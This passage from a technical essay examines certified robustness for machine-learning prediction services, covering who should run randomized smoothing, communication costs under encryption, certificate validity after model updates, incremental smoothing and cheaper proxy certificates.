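There seems to be no published reply, but Cullen and colleagues answer two objections themselves. They accept the first, that even an incomplete guarantee improves security, but respond that complacency could cancel out the improvement. To the second, that certificates are still a research tool for experts who know their limits, they respond that experts will pass the results on to managers and customers who don't know those limits.

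Their proposals include open, audited code modelled on OpenDP, a shared library for differential privacy. This would help with several of the faults described above, since reviewers could check the noise, the rounding and the statistical test once for everybody. But it would not show that a provider runs the audited code.

Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, because an attacker who knows the radius knows where not to search. This conflicts with the services considered here, where a loan applicant or patient is supposed to receive the certificate. A provider could reduce the risk by certifying the same fixed radius for everyone, as Phoenix does. If it also hid the vote margin, the client would learn only whether the input passed.

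## Communication cost and changes to a deployed model

Jovanović and colleagues give two further reasons for the provider to run smoothing. They expect that if clients run it instead, communication will increase, and guarantees will be harder to add to an existing service or change later. Neither reason depends on anyone's honesty, so both would apply even with a careful provider and a careful client. But they make both claims in a single sentence of their paper and test neither experimentally.

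### Counting messages without encryption

When the provider runs smoothing, the client sends one input and receives one answer, but when the client runs it, every noisy copy is a separate query. Certifying one input then takes 160 queries with Phoenix's settings for the digit model, 2,000 with the number of copies Zargarbashi and colleagues use, and 100,000 in a typical research experiment.

Noise also makes each copy larger. A digit image has 784 pixels of one byte each. Adding Gaussian noise turns the pixels into fractions, which usually take four bytes each, so 160 copies come to about 0.5 MB, or 640 times the size of the original. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has about 150,000 values, and 2,000 noisy copies come to 1.2 GB, which takes eight minutes to send at 20 megabits per second. Image compression would help little, because random noise has no patterns to exploit.

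A different interface would avoid nearly all of this traffic. The client could send its input once, together with a noise level and a random seed, and the provider could generate the noisy copies from the seed and return 160 classes. The client would still choose the parameters and count the votes. It would lose hardly any privacy, since a provider that receives the noisy copies can average them to recover the original anyway. Nor would it need to trust the provider more, because a dishonest provider can invent answers with either interface. However, the provider would have to build the interface, and the client could no longer run its own denoiser between the noise and the model.

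The claim about communication is therefore true of ordinary prediction services, but the extra traffic comes from how they accept queries. If a service accepts queries differently, a client can control the procedure without the extra traffic.

### An estimate for encrypted inputs

The number of encrypted messages is a poor guide to traffic because the size of a ciphertext depends on what the provider computes with it. In Phoenix's scheme, a ciphertext consists of polynomials with N coefficients each, and every coefficient is a whole number below a limit Q. Each successive multiplication uses up part of Q, so a calculation with more of them needs a larger Q, which in turn requires a larger N to keep the encryption secure.

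With the settings of Jovanović and colleagues, Q has 60 bits plus 50 for each multiplication in a row. If a ciphertext has the usual two polynomials, its size is

2 × N × (60 + 50 × number of multiplications in a row) bits.

Phoenix's digit model needs 53 multiplications in a row and uses N = 2¹⁷ = 131,072. A 784-byte image therefore becomes one ciphertext of 2 × 131,072 × 2,710 bits, or about 89 MB.

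If the client does the smoothing and accepts raw scores, the provider only has to run the network, which takes 5 multiplications in a row. If N = 2¹⁴ = 16,384 is secure enough for this shorter calculation, each ciphertext takes up only 1.27 MB and holds 4 noisy copies instead of 32. The 160 copies then fill 40 ciphertexts, or about 51 MB. The client uploads less data even though it sends 160 images instead of one.

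The same estimate for Phoenix's other two models gives a mixed picture:

| Model | Phoenix | Client smooths, provider returns raw scores | Client smooths, provider returns only classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 89 MB | 51 MB | 420 MB |
| Photographs | 95 MB | 150 MB | 810 MB |
| Income | 69 MB | 20 MB | 130 MB |

The photograph model has one more layer, so the client needs N = 2¹⁵. Each photograph takes up four times as much room as a digit, so only two copies fit into a ciphertext. The income model has few attributes, so 128 copies fit. Packing noisy digits together, instead of putting each in its own ciphertext, reduces the client's upload from about 200 MB to 51 MB.

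The last column applies when the provider picks the winning class for every copy under encryption, to protect its model from theft. This again requires the long tournament among the scores and therefore large ciphertexts, and the client has to send several. Here the claim of Jovanović and colleagues clearly holds. The savings in the middle column come from giving up that protection, because the client receives 160 sets of raw scores.

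A seed would also reduce the upload here. The provider can copy an encrypted input and add noise to the copies without using up any multiplications, so a client could encrypt a digit once, in 1.27 MB, and send it with the seed for the noise. If the client accepted raw scores, its upload would be a seventieth of Phoenix's. This figure is a calculation, and nobody appears to have tested such a system.

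These figures leave out the rotation keys, which the client sends once, before its first query, so that the provider can rotate ciphertexts. The provider needs a separate key for each rotation distance it uses. In the key format of Microsoft SEAL, the encryption library behind Phoenix, one key for the digit model would be nearly 5 GB by the same estimate, compared with about 9 MB for the client-side version. Other formats are more compact, but for someone who applies for only one loan, the keys could easily be larger than the query.

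Computation is currently a bigger obstacle than traffic. Uploading 89 MB at 20 megabits per second takes 36 seconds, and Phoenix then computes for 15 minutes. If special hardware brought the computation below one second, as Jovanović and colleagues hope, the upload would become the slowest step.

They also explain why they did not use secure multiparty computation, which typically needs a lot of communication and a client that stays online throughout. Smoothing makes both drawbacks worse because the parties have to repeat the exchange for many noisy copies of the input. Certification without noise avoids the copies, but the parties still have to send data. SecureCROWN's parties exchanged up to 604 MB per run, and PANDA's proofs were up to 32 MB.

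### Why a changed model needs new certificates

Providers often change a model after deployment. They quantize it to save memory, prune it by removing the weights that matter least, or retrain it on new data. Each change produces a different function, and a certificate applies only to the function it was computed for.

Retraining can invalidate a certificate without changing the prediction at the original input, as the toy network from the explanation of linear bound propagation shows. Its input is x = 1, which may move by up to 0.5, and its margin is 2 − 0.5 × ReLU(4x − 3). The certificate guarantees a margin of at least 0.5. If retraining changes the factor 0.5 to 0.8, the margin at x = 1 falls from 1.5 to 1.2, so the prediction there stays the same. At x = 1.5, however, the margin falls to −0.4 and the prediction flips. A client who only compared the old and new predictions at x = 1 would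 not notice that the certificate no longer holds.

In smoothing, a change to the model alters the share of noisy copies that the leading class wins. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, measured how often image classifiers and their modified versions disagree about the same noisy copy. For 8-bit quantization, their upper bound on the disagreement averaged 1% or less. For an ImageNet network with 20% of its weights pruned, it averaged between 7% and 9%, depending on the noise level. If a certificate requires a share of 75%, a prediction with a 95% share would survive either change, but one with 78% might not survive the pruning, and someone would have to check it to find out.

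After a model changes, an old certificate remains true of the old model, but it becomes misleading when someone relies on it to predict what the service will do now. If a bank certifies a loan decision in March and retrains its model in April, the certificate still describes the March decision accurately. But suppose a hospital certifies a set of sample scans in spring and uses the results to decide which small measurement errors it can ignore. If the provider prunes the model in summer without telling anyone, the hospital will go on ignoring those errors even though the certificate may not apply to the pruned model.

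### What each side has to do after a change

| Arrangement | Work for the provider | Work for the client | Can the client notice an unannounced change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Estimate the error bound again on test data, and rerun the procedure | Decrypt the new result | Not reliably |
| Smoothing through ordinary queries | Answer the queries | Send all the noisy copies again | Sometimes, by repeating old queries |
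| REaaS | Compute new radii | Get new feature vectors for all training images, retrain its own classifier and certify again | Yes, if the feature vector of a saved image changes |
| SecureCROWN | Share the new weights | Repeat the run for every rival class | Only if the certified margin for a saved input changes |
| FairProof and PANDA | Publish a new commitment and prove every certificate again | Check the new proofs | Yes, because proofs no longer match the old commitment |

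REaaS puts the most work on the client, because the client's classifier depends on the provider's encoder. A hospital that trained its classifier on 10,000 images has to query the service 10,000 times before it can certify any predictions.

Phoenix supports the claim of Jovanović and colleagues well when the provider changes the guarantee. They replaced Gaussian noise with uniform noise between −2 and 2, so the guarantee applies to the sum of the absolute pixel changes instead of the Euclidean distance. If the leading class has a share of at least τ, the certified radius is 2 × 2 × (τ − 0.5), so a radius of 0.5 requires a share of 62.5%. The provider retrained the digit model with this noise and certified 62.1% of the images. A client's software could stay the same because the result arrives in the same form.

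Replacing the network with a deeper one can be harder, because each additional layer needs four more multiplications in a row. For the digit model, one more layer raises the total from 53 to 57 and makes Q 200 bits longer, so every client has to encrypt with new settings and create new keys. The provider can avoid this by reserving room for a deeper network from the start, but then every ciphertext is larger and every operation slower in the meantime. Changing only the weights does not require new settings or keys.

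When clients run smoothing, a new noise level or threshold has to reach each of them. The provider could send updates without new software by publishing the recommended parameters in a file that the client's program reads before each run, so that one edit changes them for everyone. But the provider could not ensure that clients follow the recommendation, so for a fairness certificate that a regulator relies on, changing a single system is still safer.

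Adding guarantees to an existing service is easier for the client than for the provider. Salman and colleagues certified predictions from four commercial image services without changing them. To offer Phoenix, a provider has to retrain its network with noise and quadratic functions, choose limits for the scores and build the encrypted tournament. A client that wants certificates can start immediately, and other clients don't have to do anything.

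Both arrangements require the client to know when the model changes. If the provider is honest, attaching a version number or commitment to each answer would be enough, since the client's software could then mark old certificates as expired. A legal duty to reassess the system would not ensure that the client learns of every change, because a planned update can void every certificate without requiring a new assessment.

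### Incremental Randomized Smoothing

Recertifying from scratch repeats a lot of work if the new model differs only slightly from the old one. Ugare and colleagues reuse the old votes in a method called Incremental Randomized Smoothing. They describe it as the first incremental method for certificates that have a probability of error. Earlier incremental verifiers reuse parts of deterministic proofs, but they say these verifiers cannot handle networks as large as those for ImageNet.

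Suppose class k wins on at least a share p of the noisy copies with the old model, and the two models disagree on at most a share ζ of them. If the new model gives a copy some other label than k, then either the old model did so too, or the models disagree about this copy. The first happens for at most 1 − p of all copies and the second for at most ζ. Class k therefore keeps at least p − ζ with the new model, and the certified radius is

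R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p − ζ).

If p − ζ is not above one half, the procedure abstains. In practice, it works like this:

1. While certifying the old model, save the leading class, the lower bound p, the seed for each noisy copy and the old model's answer to it.
2. Recreate some of the noisy copies from their seeds and run only the new model on them.
3. Count the disagreements with the saved answers and compute an upper confidence bound ζ.
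4. Subtract ζ from p and calculate the new radius.

Suppose σ = 1 and k won 80,000 of 100,000 copies in the old run. With an error level of 0.001, p is 0.796 and the old radius is 0.83. Suppose also that the new model agrees with the old one on all of 1,000 recreated copies. With another error level of 0.001 for this step, ζ is 1 − 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.007. The new share is therefore at least 0.789, and the new radius is 0.80. Certifying the new model from scratch with 1,000 copies, 800 wins and the same total error of 0.002 would give a radius of only about 0.71.

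The saving arises because estimating a share to a given precision takes far fewer samples when the share is close to zero than when it is near 50%. In an example from Ugare and colleagues, the same precision takes 41,500 samples if the true share is 5% and 216,900 if it is 50%. Nearly identical models have a disagreement rate close to zero, while the leading class often has a share well below one.

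Subtracting ζ reduces the certified radius most when p is close to one. At σ = 1, lowering p from 0.995 to 0.988 reduces the radius from 2.58 to 2.26. When p is above 0.99 (0.995 for ImageNet), the method therefore does not use the old votes and certifies the new model in the ordinary way.

### How much time it saves

Ugare and colleagues certified 500 CIFAR-10 photographs for an 8-bit version of a 110-layer network in 0.71 hours, compared with 2.91 hours from scratch, and reached the same average radius. This was the largest speedup in the main experiment, at 4.1 times. The gain on ImageNet was much smaller, with 22.5 hours instead of 27.8 in one comparison and 40.6 instead of 53.9 in another. For ImageNet networks with 20% of their weights removed, the method was slower than certifying from scratch at two of the three noise levels. These times exclude the run on the original model, which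 both approaches need.

The method also cannot restore a radius to its old size, because ζ is never zero. In one test, it was worthwhile only if the new run used at most about 70% as many copies as the old one. Someone who can do a full run gets a better certificate that way.

Ugare and colleagues tested quantization and pruning but not retraining. The formula holds for any two models, so its usefulness after retraining depends on how much the old and new models disagree. If they disagreed on 10% of noisy copies, a share of 0.80 would fall to 0.70, and the radius at σ = 1 would fall from 0.84 to 0.52. Every prediction with a share below 0.60 would lose its certificate. After extensive retraining, a new certification run is probably better.

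The method is designed for developers who compare many versions of a network on one fixed set of test images. In a service, it suits a client that does its own smoothing. The saved data took up less than 2 MB even for the largest experiment, and the client already has the input. A provider would need to keep its clients' scans or loan records to do the same, and in Phoenix it could not read the old votes.

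Repeating old queries can also reveal an unannounced update. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, a different answer for even one of the 1,000 copies proves that something has changed.

Reusing the old noisy copies is risky if the client does not trust the provider. The provider has seen those copies, so it could build a new model that agrees with the old one on them and differs elsewhere. Fresh noise would prevent this, but the client would then need the old model's answers to the new copies, and the provider may have withdrawn the old model. A client that does not trust the provider should therefore certify the new model from scratch.

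### Cheaper certificates with a weaker guarantee

Another response to frequent changes is to make every certificate cheaper. The quick check of Zargarbashi and colleagues, which they call a proxy certificate, works as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred typical inputs and run the full smoothing procedure on each.
2. Add noise to each input once, and record the model's score for the predicted class.
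3. Choose a pass mark for this score that very few of the inputs without a certificate exceed.
4. For a new input, pick the answer by a vote over 50 noisy copies. Then run the model on one more noisy copy and approve the answer if its score exceeds the pass mark.

The pass mark has to allow for attacks, although the inputs in step 1 are clean. Suppose the target is that at most 5% of all future inputs are both altered so that the answer flips and approved anyway. With σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.25, the permitted rate on clean inputs is

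Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.25/0.5) = 1.6%.

The method adds one imaginary failure to the count as a precaution. With 200 inputs, it gives approval only if at most two lack a certificate, because (1 + 2)/201 is 1.5%, which is within the limit, and (1 + 3)/201 is 2.0%, which exceeds it. With fewer than 62 inputs, the method would approve nothing, even if every input had a certificate.

A single client could easily misread the 5%, which is a share of all inputs, including those the method rejects. If the method approves half of them, up to one approval in ten could be false without breaking the guarantee. The 5% is also an average over many inputs and the choice of calibration set.

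Zargarbashi and colleagues measured the proxy's errors by class on clean CIFAR-10 photographs at a radius of 0.12. The proxy approved 47% of the images, and the full procedure would have refused about 6% of those. The figure was about 4% for ships but 12% for cats and deer. The proxy rarely approved images of cats and deer, so these errors have little effect on the average. The true error rates may be lower, since the full procedure also refuses some stable answers.

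Approvals for a patient with an unusual condition could be wrong far more often than the hospital's overall error rate suggests, as they were for the cats. The patient could learn something from the score, because errors were concentrated just above the pass mark. In one range of scores there, 10% to 11% of the images were false approvals, compared with 0.1% for the tenth of images with the highest scores. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest a separate pass mark for each class, which would require more calibration data.

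The method is recommended for tasks that tolerate occasional errors, such as monitoring a system's robustness or deciding which inputs need the full procedure. When it is used to select inputs, the speedup on ImageNet falls from 3.8 times at radius zero to 1.3 times at radius 0.5, because the proxy rejects more inputs. The answers the proxy approves still have only the weaker guarantee.

Using a single run of the model for both the answer and the approval reduces client-side certification even further, to one query. But the answer comes from one random noisy copy of the scan, so the same scan could get a different answer the next time.

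Someone has to set the pass mark again whenever the model changes. With 200 inputs and 2,000 copies each, this takes 400,000 runs of the model, but all later certificates take little computation. Incremental smoothing could shorten this step, since the calibration inputs are a fixed set. The paper discusses recalibration only for changes in the inputs, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner, and recommends running the full procedure on a few recent inputs.

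The provider can usually calibrate the check better than the client can. It sees many typical inputs (unless they are encrypted), and it can apply the pass mark without revealing any scores. A client could calibrate the check only if the provider returned scores, which providers have good reason to withhold. Leaving calibration to the provider therefore saves messages but requires more trust in the provider, because a single client cannot verify the pass mark.

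### Smoothing on the client's own device

Sending the model to the client eliminates query traffic. Phones and small devices often run quantized models, and some of their chips can only calculate with whole numbers. Ordinary smoothing adds fractional noise, so Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, developed a version that uses only whole numbers.

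Their noise follows a discrete Gaussian distribution, which gives each whole number x a probability proportional to e^(−x²/2σ²). For σ = 1, the probability is about 40% for 0, 24% each for 1 and −1, and 5% each for 2 and −2. The rest of the procedure stays the same, and the guarantee covers changes in whole steps, such as changes in brightness level.

Lin and colleagues consider rounding ordinary Gaussian noise but reject the idea, partly because the rounding error would be hard to account for in a proof. This objection seems too strong for inputs made of whole numbers. Rounding the noise and then adding it gives the same result as adding it and then rounding, so one can treat the rounding as part of the model and apply the original theorem. The repair Voráček and Hein published a year later uses rounded Gaussian noise in this way. The other objection, that drawing Gaussian noise normally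 requires fractional arithmetic, still holds, although a device could store rounded noise in advance.

On ordinary processors and mobile devices, the whole-number version ran four to five times as fast as smoothing with the original network, with comparable accuracy. A small test also showed that quantization alone does not protect a network from attack. Lin and colleagues altered 100 photographs to fool the original network, and the accuracy of its 8-bit version fell as well, even though the attack did not account for quantization.

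When the client runs the model on its own device, it no longer has to worry about invented answers or about the model changing halfway through a run. It can store the version number with each certificate and recertify after an update. But the provider has to hand over its weights, which in Phoenix stay on the provider's machines. It also has to deliver every update to every device, and some clients will delay installing updates, so several versions will be in use at once, each with its own certificates.
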